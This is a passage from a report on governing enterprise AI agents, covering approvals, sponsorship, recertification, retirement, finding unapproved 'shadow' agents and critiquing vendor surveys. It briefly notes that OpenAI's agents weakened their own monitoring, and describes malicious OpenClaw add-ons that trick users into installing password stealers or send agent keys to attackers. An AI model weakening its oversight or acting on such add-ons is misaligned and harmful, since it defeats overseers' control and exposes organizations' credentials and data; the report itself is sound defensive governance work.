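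| Different model or version | Approval void | The same instructions may produce different actions |
| New user group, such as purchasing staff | Approval void | People outside finance could see or influence payment drafts |
| Rewritten instructions | Approval void | They determine how the agent uses its access |
| New trigger, or a new agent that can call it | Approval void | The agent may act at a new time or for a new party |
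| New clerk in accounts payable | Log entry | The approver already accepted this group |
| Replacement of an expiring certificate by the operations team | Log entry | The agent's access stays the same |
| Removal of a permission | Log entry | The agent can do less |
| New display name | Log entry | Nothing else changes |

The builder shouldn't decide which edits to the instructions are trivial. Changing "$5" to "$50" in the rule about price differences adds one character, but it lets the agent draft payments for invoices that used to go to a clerk. The approver usually needs to read only the changed lines, but the builder should rerun every test, because a new line may change how the model applies an old one.

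The approved version of an agent should stay in use while a new version is under review. Otherwise builders must either stop the agent or skip the review, and some will skip it.

Software can detect most of these changes. In Infosys' design, a service compares an agent's software with its registered definition before giving the agent an identity. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends comparing an agent's current goals with the approved ones before the agent acts.

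Other changes leave the agent's own settings untouched. A supplier may update a model without changing its name. Accounts payable might start accepting expense claims at the invoice address, so the agent begins to read medical receipts in a mailbox it could already open. Only the sponsor is likely to notice that change. Permissions inherited from the blueprint can also grow after approval. The register therefore needs regular exports of each agent's actual access, not a list someone typed in at approval.

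### When a sponsor leaves

If the head of accounts payable, who sponsors the invoice agent, resigns or moves to another department, someone else has to decide whether the agent should continue. Rencore, which sells software for managing Microsoft systems, warns that if nobody takes over as sponsor, requests to review the agent's access go to an account that can no longer act on them.

When a sponsor leaves, Microsoft automatically passes sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. Companies can also have Entra email the manager and any other sponsors when a sponsor leaves or changes jobs, although *Control 2.26*, guidance for financial firms, lists these email tasks as in preview.

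An automatic transfer of sponsorship can break separation of duties. If the head of accounts payable reports to the finance controller, the transfer makes the controller the sponsor of an agent that the controller approved. At the next review, the controller would both request the agent's renewal and decide whether to grant it. The company should check each transfer against its list of approvers and access administrators, and choose another sponsor if there is a conflict.

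The new sponsor may also know nothing about the agent. Microsoft's *Configure and Apply Agent Lifecycle Management* recommends a new review whenever ownership changes. For the invoice agent, the new sponsor could have 30 days to read its entry and confirm that accounts payable still needs it. If the sponsor doesn't confirm this in time, the operations team would suspend the agent.

A group can also be a sponsor, so that the agent doesn't depend on one person. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) limits sponsor groups to Microsoft 365 groups and dynamic membership groups. Entra uses a rule to fill a dynamic group, such as everyone with the job title "accounts payable manager", so sponsorship follows the job. But a reorganization that changes the title could empty the group, and in a large group each member may assume that someone else is overseeing the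 agent. Two named sponsors are probably better for an agent that drafts payments.

When an owner leaves, the operations team should also replace every credential that person could have copied.

### Inactive agents and recertification

Some agents are no longer needed even though their owners are still at the organization. According to the tracker, Microsoft has a preview policy that notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Administrators can turn the policy on, choose which agents it covers and name fallback recipients for the notices.

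The year between disabling and deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but the 90-day limit is too short for some agents. An agent that runs only on the first day of each quarter has gaps of 90 to 92 days, so the policy could disable it just before it is due to run. The company should exempt such agents by name and record when each one next needs to run. The policy may also miss an agent that a timer starts every morning, even though nobody reads its output.

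Recertification is a periodic decision on whether an agent and its access should continue. It covers both cases because a person has to make the decision. In May 2026 a Microsoft employee wrote that customers using Agent 365 handled these reviews manually, with more automation planned. The tracker has since listed a preview of lifecycle policies that can require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors. The policies include notices, grace periods and enforcement if nobody responds.

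The invoice agent's access lasts six months, so its review should finish before then. The sponsor confirms that the agent is still useful, the access administrators check which permissions it has used, and the approver decides whether to renew its access. An agent that only reads internal records could have a yearly review by its sponsor and one other person, while one that can release payments might need a review every three months.

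The review software's settings can undermine all this. Ping Identity's setup example requires reviewers to give a reason when they revoke an agent's access but not when they keep it, which makes keeping access easier for reviewers who already confirm nearly everything. For agents, the company should require a reason to keep each sensitive permission. The example also leaves out access that agents have only through roles, and it lets access continue if reviewers miss the deadline, though Ping Identity suggests that later reviews could revoke it automatically. The review's listed owner, "AGT001 CrewAI", appears to be an agent.

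Recertification becomes unmanageable if nobody retires agents. Suppose approvers accept 36 of the 40 requests they receive each week. After a year the company has about 1,870 more agents, and reviewing each of them twice a year takes about 72 reviews a week. The approval team in the earlier example can handle only 50 a week, including new requests. Companies can reduce the load by reviewing a shared template once instead of every copy, and by letting low-tier agents expire unless their sponsors renew them.

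### Retiring an agent

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of organizations reviewed their agents' permissions and 59% clearly documented their agents' purpose, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. 19% were highly confident that they fully retired their agents. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, adds that 52% of organizations had a defined process for creating or onboarding agents.

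The survey covered 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for managing agents, paid for it and helped write the questions (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). An organization without a formal process may still retire agents case by case, so the survey doesn't show that 79% never retire them. Similarly, in the Oasis-sponsored survey, fewer than a quarter of organizations had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities.

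Stopping an agent's program is not enough to cut off access, because a copied key may still open the mailbox, just as the stolen Drift tokens worked outside Drift's own software. Woollacott, in *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, reports that 49% of organizations in another survey disabled identities or revoked tokens to control agents, while 42% shut down the computing environment where an agent ran.

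Before retiring the invoice agent, the operations team also has to find out what depends on it. The cash forecast agent reads its payment drafts. If the drafts stop, the forecast may show, without any error message, that the company owes its suppliers nothing. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a governance model that records every delegation from one agent to another. Such a record would identify agents that the invoice agent gives work to, but not the forecast agent, which only reads the invoice agent's drafts. The team therefore also needs the wider map of influence from the access check.

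Suppose the finance system's supplier adds invoice matching, and the sponsor decides that the company no longer needs the agent. The operations team could retire it in this order:

1. List every agent, person and report that uses the invoice agent or its output, and agree on a replacement for each.
2. Suspend the agent identity for a full month, so that a forgotten month-end task has a chance to come to light.
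3. Revoke the agent's credentials and permissions in every system, including any rights inside the finance system and keys from other services. If the agent has a separate user account, disable that too.
4. Try the old credentials and confirm that each system refuses them.
5. Save the instructions, logs and approval history where the builder can't change them, then close the register entry.
6. Delete the identity when the company no longer needs it for investigations.

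If the company is retiring an agent because someone has attacked it, the third step comes first. According to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a sponsor can start the process alone by soft-deleting the agent, and only an owner or administrator can restore it.

There is little research on how much a retirement process helps. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) simulated healthcare organizations with no governance, with only a register, with a basic risk framework, and with a fuller system that ties retirement to revoking credentials. The fuller system had 56% to 63% fewer incidents than no governance, but about 80% of that benefit disappeared when adoption stalled partway. The simulation used assumed probabilities for events and detection, and its simpler models did not explicitly include automated retirement, so the fuller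 system's advantage came partly from how the simulation was set up.

When the blueprint's last agent retires, the team should also revoke the permissions that administrators granted through the blueprint and disable it. Otherwise, someone could recreate the invoice agent with much of its old access and no new approval.

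## Finding agents that nobody approved

Comparing the register with live systems reveals an unapproved agent only if the agent has its own account in one of those systems. A shadow agent, which runs without the organization's knowledge or approval, may use somebody else's account or run on a platform that nobody thought to check. The organization has to search for these agents in other ways, and it needs a rough estimate of how many it has missed.

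### How shadow agents arise

An employee who builds a shadow agent may think of it as automating a chore. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that these agents tend to appear in the tools staff use to build legitimate ones. In the survey behind it, respondents most often named internal automation and scripts (51%), followed by AI platforms (47%), online software with built-in automation (40%) and developers' own workflows (40%).

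Scripts can turn into agents gradually. Suppose a program has exported invoices every night for six years under a service account that someone approved at the time. A developer adds a call to an AI model to tidy up suppliers' names, and later lets the model choose which record to update. The account and the schedule haven't changed, but the program is now an agent. tianpan.co's *Shadow Agents* (2026) points out that code reviewers look for bugs and security holes, and may not notice that three new lines have turned a script into an agent that needs different governance.

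Companies often approve an AI platform but not the agents people build with it. An employee might make an assistant in Copilot Studio, connect it to a mailbox and share it with a few colleagues. Most companies have several platforms to watch. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) found that only 5% of organizations used a single agent platform, while 43% used four or more.

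A supplier can also add an agent to software the company already uses. If the supplier of the finance system releases an invoice assistant and a supervisor switches it on, the company has a new agent without a new supplier, login or bill. The company reviewed the finance system's security before the assistant existed.

Personal agents on work computers need even less from the company. OpenClaw, a free AI agent formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, works like the local agents described earlier and can also take instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Most people install it with a one-line command, according to Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* (2026), and many then give it access to the whole disk because that is easier than working out what access it needs.

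### Where to look and what each search misses

Suppose an accounts payable employee has built an unapproved invoice agent. The table gives a rough judgment of which searches would find the agent, depending on where it runs.

| Where the agent runs | Identity logs | Consent records | Network traffic | Endpoint scan | Spending | Asking staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old script with its own service account | Unlikely | No | Perhaps | Unlikely | Perhaps | Likely, if the developer is still there |
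| Copilot Studio | Likely | No | No | No | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| A new feature of the finance system | No | No | No | No | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| An outside service, through a work account | Perhaps | Likely | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| A work laptop, through the browser | Unlikely | No | Perhaps | Likely | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| A personal computer | Unlikely | Perhaps | No | No | No | Perhaps |

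Identity logs record which accounts signed in, when and from where. They work well for finding agents that have their own identities, such as new Copilot Studio agents, but poorly for finding agents that use a person's identity. Roval AI's *Shadow agents* gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's permissions 200 times an hour while the identity system shows only a user with normal access. An analyst could look for activity at that rate, or at three in the morning, but a slow agent that works office hours would look like its user.

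Shared keys cause a similar problem, because the log doesn't show which program used the key. In an Okta survey described below, 21% of organizations governed agents' access through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions.

Consent records list the outside applications that employees have allowed into their work accounts and the permissions they granted. An administrator can sort the list by permission and start with applications that can read all of someone's mail. But an application's name may not show that it is an agent, and each list covers only one system, so a company that uses both Microsoft and Google has to check two lists. If an employee forwards invoices to a personal account and connects the agent there, the agent won't appear in either list.

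Network traffic shows which computers contact AI services. Monitoring it works best for finding unapproved agents when few programs have a reason to contact those services. As tianpan.co observes, an agent inside an approved service produces traffic that looks like the service's normal activity. An AI feature of the finance system, for example, communicates with the same address as the rest of the system. Some agents run in isolated environments on a developer's machine, which can hide them from security tools. In *How to Discover Shadow AI Agents in Your Enterprise*, kenhuangus describes a coding assistant in one of these environments that had access to a live code repository and that the company's security tools could not detect.

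Endpoint scans search the company's computers for known agent programs and the files they leave behind. In *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, Ullrich (2026) points administrators to ready-made scripts for this. A scan misses agents that don't match its search criteria. For example, Bitdefender's sample query searches for running programs with "openclaw" in their names, so it could miss a copy that still runs under an older name and would miss a program that isn't running at the time. A company can combine the query with a search for the program's folders and an external scan for copies that are open to the internet.

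Scans cover only the company's own equipment. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* warns that employees barred from installing OpenClaw at work can still run it on personal devices, which often hold saved logins for work email and internal tools.

Spending records such as expense claims, company card statements and cloud bills can lead to agents that technical searches missed. Examples are a $20 monthly charge from an AI supplier or a jump in one team's bill for model use. Free tools, trial accounts and features included in an existing license do not appear in these records.

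Asking staff takes little effort, and it is the only method with some chance of working in every row of the table. A developer may explain what an old script does now. But people forget what they built, leave the company, or don't think of a feature they switched on as an agent, and those who know they broke a rule have a reason to keep quiet.

None of these methods reliably finds the new feature in the finance system. To find it, an administrator has to open the settings of each approved product and check which agent features are on, ideally after every major update.

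### What the surveys asked

Several surveys have tried to measure how common shadow agents are. The Cloud Security Alliance announced the main one, the Token Security survey mentioned earlier, in the press release *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The Alliance ran another for Zenity, which also sells agent security software, and described it in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Okta, which sells identity software, published *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey of executives and office workers, and *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of security executives.

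| Survey | Respondents | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year; 68% had high confidence in their visibility |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | 54% reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents |
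| Okta, workers and executives | 492 workers, 292 executives | March 2026 | 52% of workers had used an AI tool without approval; 90% of executives were confident in their visibility |
| Okta, security executives | 306 security executives | June 2026 | 47% were confident they could identify all their agents; 68% saw at least some unsanctioned use of AI |

The 82% is the share of respondents who said they had discovered a previously unknown agent during the past year. The press release's headline says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but an agent is no longer unknown once the organization has found it. Some may have found only a single harmless one, although 41% had made such discoveries more than once. The Alliance's article words the finding as at least one agent "or workflow", which could include simple automation that no AI model controls. But some of the remaining 18% may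 have found nothing because they didn't look.

If every respondent answered both questions, at least half (82% + 68% − 100%) were highly confident in their visibility and had also found an agent they didn't know about. The Alliance treats this as misplaced confidence, which is probably true of many, but an organization that searches well will also find more agents and could reasonably be confident because of it. The Alliance makes a more useful distinction between knowing enough to run things day to day and knowing enough to be sure that every agent is under control. Okta asked security executives about the harder standard, identifying all agents, and fewer than half were confident, with fewer than 30% strongly agreeing.

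The Zenity survey's range of 1 to 100 is too wide to distinguish a company with one unapproved assistant from a company that has lost control. Its figures on ownership are more informative. Only 15% of organizations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and the most common answer was that 26% to 50% did.

Okta's 52% figure is about AI tools, including chatbots and writing assistants as well as agents. Okta surveyed only workers who had used AI in the previous three months, so the figure doesn't describe all employees. The 90% came from executives whom the research firm recruited separately, so the survey can't show that any particular executive was wrong about their own staff.

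### Where the 14.4% comes from

Articles about shadow agents often repeat that only 14.4% of agents went live with full security and IT approval. Shadow AI Watch (2026) traces the figure to *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, published on 4 February by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs. The report drew on a survey of 919 people and a separate December 2025 survey of 750 technology executives at large firms in the United States and Britain.

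Sources differ on whether the 14.4% figure for full approval is a share of agents or of organizations. Shadow AI Watch treats it as a share of agents. Dumbris (2026), in *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval*, does the same at first, but then explains that 14.4% of organizations had full approval for all their agents.

The 14.4% figure for full approval could be a share of organizations or a share of agents, and the two readings give very different results. Shadow AI Watch gives Gravitee's average as 37 agents per organization. If 14.4% of organizations had approved every agent and each of the others had missed just one, almost 98% of all agents would have full approval, rather than 14.4%. The remaining 85.6% also includes agents with partial approval, which are not shadow agents in the sense used here. Quoting the figure as a share of agents is not justified until the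 unit is clear.

Another Gravitee figure differs between the company's press release and news coverage. Gravitee's press release (2026) says that 47% of agents are not actively monitored or secured. DIGIT instead reported that organizations monitor or secure an average of 47% of their agents, and CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* likewise reported that more than half are unmonitored.

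Gravitee estimated in February that large American and British firms had 3 million agents. In June it put the number at 7,239,650, based on another survey of 750 executives, according to *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026). Agents may well have multiplied that fast, but both estimates scale up executives' guesses to a whole market, so they could differ this much without any growth. The method also can't support a figure as precise as 7,239,650.

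### Vendor surveys and measured counts

Every survey above had a sponsor that sells a remedy for the problem. Zenity and Token Security each helped write the questions for their surveys, although the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Gravitee's press release gives the figure of 3 million agents and, within a few paragraphs, describes Gravitee's product. Dumbris uses the same figure to promote a different product.

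Survey sponsors can get an alarming result without falsifying anything. They can ask about a broad category such as "AI tools", count suspected incidents along with confirmed ones, and put the worst number in the headline. A survey that found few shadow agents would make a poor advertisement, so its sponsor might not publish it. People who already worry about AI security may also be more willing to answer. All of this pushes the published figures up, but respondents can't report agents they haven't discovered, which pushes the figures down.

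Other figures measure only concern. *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats* (Ward, 2026) reports a Nutanix survey in which 87% of executives agreed that shadow AI creates business risk. Executives could agree with that without having found any shadow AI.

Some security companies have counted what they observed in customers' systems instead:

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
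| Silverfort | Agent identities in customers' Entra tenants | Slightly more than half of tenants used them; almost half of those had over 100 |
| Balilti (2026), in *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* | Token Security customers with employees using OpenClaw | 22% |
| Netskope, cited by Shadow AI Watch | Organizations where users ran agents built with popular frameworks on the organization's own machines, August 2025 | 5.5% |
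| Reco, cited by Adebayo (2026), in *Shadow AI is already inside your company* | AI tools without IT oversight | Four in five tools; 414 per 1,000 employees at small companies |

Silverfort's counts imply that about a quarter of its customers' tenants had more than 100 agent identities. This is strong evidence that agents are no longer rare, but it doesn't show whether anyone approved them, since the identities could all be listed in a register. Silverfort also doesn't say how many customers it examined.

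Token Security found its 22% figure in less than a week. Its post is now dated October 2026, but *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks* (Tarre, 2026) reported the same figure on 29 January, so the figure reflects the first burst of interest in the product. A company of 10,000 people counts toward the 22% even if only one developer there uses it.

At Reco's rate, a firm of 50 people would have about 21 unsanctioned tools. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported on the same research in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*. Like Okta's survey of workers, the research covers AI tools of every kind, and most of them may be unable to take any action.

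The measured counts also come from vendors, and their customers aren't typical because they have already bought security software. Still, a program observed on a computer is better evidence than an executive's impression. The counts are consistent with the surveys. If 22% of companies had one particular agent in one month, most could plausibly have found some unknown agent or workflow over a year.

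### The Vercel breach

Harm from shadow agents is harder to document than their existence. In the Token Security survey, 65% of organizations reported an agent-related incident, but that figure includes incidents involving approved agents. The clearest case of such harm is a breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers.

In June 2025, Context.ai, a supplier of AI agents, had released an office suite for consumers, who could let its agents act in their other applications. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai's statement about the breach, says that at least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings for Google Workspace, its email and document system, appear to have let the employee do so.

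In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its systems on Amazon Web Services. It hired investigators, told one customer and shut down its consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also stolen users' access tokens and had used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

The attacker took over the employee's account and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems, according to SANS, a security training organization. Vercel's chief executive said the attacker reached customers' settings that Vercel had classed as "non-sensitive". Trend Micro, a security company, lists these events as confirmed, but does not list as confirmed a claim that someone later offered Vercel's data for sale. Vercel (2026) declared the incident closed on 16 October.

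The danger in this case came from the lasting access that the agent gave an outside company to an employee's account, not from any misbehavior by the agent. Nobody at Vercel had decided whether to allow that access. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a "definition gap" because Vercel's checks on suppliers would not cover a company it had never bought anything from. A review of consent records could have found this access, and turning off user consent would have prevented it.

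The theft resembles the one at Drift, but Drift's customers had knowingly connected it to their systems. ServiceNow itself supplied the agent behind BodySnatcher. Finding every shadow agent would not have prevented either incident, so neither is evidence for discovery tools.

### OpenClaw on company computers

Bitdefender found employees deploying hundreds of OpenClaw agents on company machines. It also examined ClawHub, a public site where people share add-ons for the agent, and found almost 900 malicious ones, nearly a fifth of the total.

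The largest group, more than 300 add-ons, made the agent display a fake error when the user first tried the add-on, along with a command that would supposedly fix it. Anyone who ran the command installed a program that steals passwords and other valuable data. Another add-on searched for the file where OpenClaw keeps its keys to services such as Amazon Web Services and sent the contents to the attacker.

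The add-ons and the installations on company machines are both real, and they are evidence that companies are exposed to an active threat. But Bitdefender doesn't name a company that lost data as a result.

The evidence in Balilti's post varies in strength. According to the post, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of copies of the agent open to the internet without a password, some of which would have let a stranger run commands. The post's most vivid story, in which an employee uses WhatsApp to ask the agent for confidential revenue figures from the company's Slack, is hypothetical.

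Adebayo cites an IBM finding that shadow AI added $670,000 to the cost of a breach. IBM's category includes more than agents, and companies with a lot of shadow AI may have weaker security in other ways, which could also raise the cost.

### Estimating how many agents remain unfound

A company that has found 150 shadow agents wants to know whether it has found nearly all of them or only half. Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks.

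Suppose the company searches outside the systems covered by its register comparison. One search finds 120 unapproved agents, another finds 90, and 60 agents are on both lists. The second search found 60 of the first search's 120, or half. If it found half of all the agents there are, and it found 90, the total must be 180:

estimated total = first search × second search / agents on both lists = 120 × 90 / 60 = 180

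The company has found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents, so about 30 remain unfound.

Chance alone makes this uncertain. A standard 95% range for these numbers runs from about 161 to 198 agents in total, which leaves between 11 and 48 unfound. The estimate is also sensitive to the overlap:

| Agents on both lists | Different agents found | Estimated total | Estimated unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
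| 45 | 165 | 240 | 75 |
| 60 | 150 | 180 | 30 |
| 75 | 135 | 144 | 9 |

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an agent no more or less likely to be on the other. Real searches usually share some blind spots. Both may easily find agents on a popular platform but miss those in old scripts. The lists then overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. If there were really 240 agents, independent searches would have about 45 in common. If shared blind spots raised that to 60, the company would calculate a total of 180 and expect to find 30 more agents when 90 remained.

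An estimate of the total number of agents based on the overlap between two searches can also be far too high if the searches cover different places. An endpoint scan finds agents on laptops, while consent records show agents that outside companies run, so few agents will be on both lists even if both are thorough. It helps to choose two searches that cover the same places by different means, such as network traffic and an endpoint scan for agents on laptops, and to make a separate estimate for each place.

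The estimate excludes agents that neither search could ever find, such as one on an employee's own phone. The company should run both searches in the same week, because agents come and go. It should also match the lists carefully, because the overlap will look too small if the same agent has a different name on each list and nobody notices.

The company can check the result by planting test agents, much as it can check approvers by planting requests. Suppose it hides 20 harmless agents in the kinds of places where staff build them, and the two searches together find 15. The searches are then catching about 75% of agents, so 150 real finds would suggest a total of 200 real agents. Twenty test agents give only a rough figure, but this method works even if the two searches aren't independent.

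### Whether strict approval drives agents underground

Some people argue that strict rules create shadow agents, because staff who can't get approval build them anyway, while others argue that good governance reduces them. Okta makes both arguments in the same report on security executives, warning that blocking tools "drives usage further underground" and reporting that companies with more mature governance have less shadow AI.

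The best evidence for the first argument is what workers say. In Okta's March survey, 57% of employees who explained why they used unapproved tools said approval was too slow or difficult, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. But more of them said their own accounts were easier to use (80%) or their team already used the tool and considered it normal (78%). Faster approval would address the first complaint but perhaps not the others. These answers don't show that people would have complied under looser rules, and blaming the process is an easy excuse.

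Okta compared companies by how mature their executives considered their governance. In the lowest category, "reactive", 25% of companies reported extensive shadow AI, compared with 13% overall, and 18% could not identify or stop a rogue agent, compared with 5% overall. In the highest category, half could revoke an agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% overall.

This comparison is partly circular. Okta defined a reactive company as one that is "just beginning to discover AI usage", and the second-highest category included companies that "struggle with shadow AI". Executives who saw a lot of shadow AI therefore had to choose a lower category, whatever their rules. Even without that problem, the survey couldn't show whether good governance or a low number of shadow agents came first, since a company with few shadow agents can govern them more easily.

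Executives' impressions may also be a poor guide to what staff do, and so a poor basis for judging governance. In France, 88% of security executives reported unsanctioned AI, compared with an average of 68%. Yet in Okta's other survey, French workers were the least likely to use it, at 31% compared with 52%. The French samples were small, with only about 34 security executives.

The two arguments are compatible because strictness and maturity differ. A company can require three people to approve a payment agent and still decide within two days, while one with almost no rules can take a month to answer an email. Staff compare the approved route with the shortcut, so a company with strict rules has to make the approved route quick and provide tools that people want to use. That seems the most sensible reading of the surveys, but none of them followed companies before and after their rules changed.

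A large company could test whether faster approval decisions reduce the number of shadow agents. It could choose half its departments at random, promise them a decision within two days for low-tier agents, and leave the process unchanged elsewhere. After three months, someone who doesn't know which departments are in which group would run the same searches in all of them. A drop in shadow agents in the departments promised faster decisions would be better evidence than any of the surveys provide.

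### What to do when a search finds an agent

The security executives in Okta's survey most often responded to shadow AI by blocking it (35%) or by bringing it under governance (29%). The better response depends on what the agent can do, so the company needs a way to contain an agent before deciding whether to block or govern it.

Suppose an endpoint scan finds an agent on a clerk's laptop. It reads invoices in the browser and drafts payments under the clerk's account. The company could respond in this order:

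1. Contain it. Because the agent can draft payments, stop it the same day and ask the supervisor to hold any drafts from that account. Keep the program's files and logs. An agent that only summarizes the clerk's own notes could keep running in the meantime.
2. Cut off its access. The agent has no identity to suspend, so sign the clerk's account out everywhere, change its password and cancel any tokens. Replace every key stored on the laptop, since OpenClaw keeps its keys in ordinary readable files.
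3. Check for an attack. Bitdefender advises treating any copy of OpenClaw on a company network as a potential incident. Look for malicious add-ons, unexpected connections and programs that the agent installed.
4. Find an owner. Here it is obviously the clerk. For an agent in an old script, the team may have to follow the service account, the bill for the AI model or the people who receive the output. If nobody claims it, keep it suspended and see who complains.
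5. Check its past work. Compare its payment drafts with the original invoices, starting with those the supervisor has already released.
6. Register it or remove it. If accounts payable needs the agent, the clerk proposes it through the normal process and it gets its own identity. Otherwise the operations team retires it.
7. Look for others. Most of Okta's respondents said their team already used the same unapproved tool, so one find is a good reason to ask the clerk's colleagues.

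Only the approver should put a contained agent back into use, as with any other agent that someone has switched off. The agent shouldn't get an easier review because it has worked well for months. A finance team that depends on it will press for a quick approval, but the approver still has to read its instructions for the first time.

### The case for an amnesty

In an amnesty, the company sets a period, perhaps four weeks, when staff can declare agents they built without approval and not be punished. Staff who know they broke a rule have good reason to hide their agents if they expect punishment, and the searches above are weakest against hidden agents. Most staff with unapproved agents may know they broke one, since only 6% of Okta's respondents said they used unapproved tools partly because they didn't know they needed approval.

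An amnesty also gives the company information that no scan provides, such as what an agent is for and who depends on it. The company can also use the declarations to test its searches. If staff declare 50 agents and the company had already found 40 of them, its searches probably caught about 80% of agents of the kind that people are willing to declare.

The main objection to an amnesty for people who declare unapproved agents is that it rewards those who ignored the rules over colleagues who waited for approval. It may also encourage staff to build agents quickly before the deadline. The company can limit both problems by covering only agents that existed before the announcement, and by promising not to punish the builders without promising to approve their agents. The promise shouldn't cover fraud, deliberate concealment of an agent's actions or damage that the builder already knew about.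 The company should suspend declared agents that can move money until someone reviews them.

An amnesty also adds to the approvers' workload. The approval team in the earlier example can handle 50 requests a week and already receives 40, so it would need at least 15 weeks to review 150 declared agents. If employees who come forward get only a long wait, fewer people will declare their agents next time. The company should first add reviewers, then start with the agents that have the most access. It should let agents that meet the self-service limits continue without a separate approver.

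## Whether existing identity governance carries over to agents

Most of the controls a company would use on its AI agents were used for staff long before agents existed. They include individual accounts, access approvals and yearly access reviews. People disagree about whether these controls suit software that chooses its own actions. If they don't, a company could give every agent an identity, an owner and a review date and still have little control over what its agents do.

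### The case that the problems are old

NIST specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that many of the challenges with agents are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". They want companies to build on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. OAuth lets a person give a program part of their access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives a running program a short-lived identity that other systems can verify.

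Fisher and Galluzzo accept that these standards will have to evolve. They also expect agents to make existing weaknesses worse, because an agent that tries many ways to reach its goal may find and use a forgotten credential.

The Drift, BodySnatcher and Vercel incidents mostly support the view that existing identity governance carries over to agents, because stolen tokens, shared secrets and excessive access are not unique to AI. OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring, which an ordinary program would not decide to do, but the old rule that no one should control their own supervision still applied.

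But if companies have struggled with shared credentials and excessive access for decades, established practice hasn't eliminated these problems even among people. Agents also add to the number of accounts that need governing. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human accounts and credentials at companies, which found 144 for every human one.

### The case for a new model

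One reader replied to Fisher and Galluzzo that "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." The invoice agent's permission to draft payments covers fraudulent payments as well as correct ones. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) makes the same point about network rules, which can let an agent reach the payments system but don't determine which payments it makes.

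Permission to do a job doesn't guarantee that a clerk or an AI agent will do it honestly or well, which is why separation of duties exists. Access rules never had to restrain clerks by themselves, because clerks also have training, a salary to lose, colleagues who might notice and a fear of prosecution. None of these restrains an agent, so the company needs stronger checks on individual transactions and a person who answers for the results.

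Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems for agents must start from first principles because agents differ from people. A person remains the same individual from one day to the next and is legally responsible for their actions, while an agent has no legal standing, may act differently on identical inputs, and can run as many copies at once. In their terms, a credential identifies the "container" and not the "content". It can prove that a trusted program is connecting, but not that the program's instructions are intact or that its next action will be within its task.

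Otsuka and colleagues mainly compare agents with people, but many of the differences also separate people from service accounts. A payroll program, for example, also has no legal standing, and anyone with its files can copy it. For authentication, an existing method has carried over to agents. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, which was designed for programs, as ready for production use for this, and report that the payments company Block already uses it with OAuth.

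The case for a new model is strongest where agents differ from both people and ordinary programs. Surapani and colleagues identify four such differences: an agent interprets its goal, can gain new tools while in use, may exist only briefly, and can pass work through several other agents. They concede that none of the security principles they apply to agents is new.

Many people who work on the problem hold a position between the two. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, widely agreed that agents bring novel threats, and that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting. The six agencies also warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. A company still has to work out which controls to adapt.

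### Control by control

| Control | What it assumes | Does an agent fit? | What the company should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | One account represents one lasting actor | Partly, since an agent can have copies and its model can change | Give each agent short-lived credentials, and tie its identity to an approved version |
| Named owner | Someone can answer for the account | Yes, if that person can see what the agent does and stop it | Give the owner access to the logs and the off switch |
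| Access request | Someone can list the access a job needs | Partly, since people can list the systems but not every action | Add checks on sensitive actions |
| Role conflicts | An account's own permissions show what it can do | Often not, because agents can use one another's | Check everything the agent can reach |
| Recertification | Unchanged access means roughly unchanged risk | No | Retest the agent's behavior, including after changes |
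| Removal on departure | Someone records a leaving date | No | Make access end by default |

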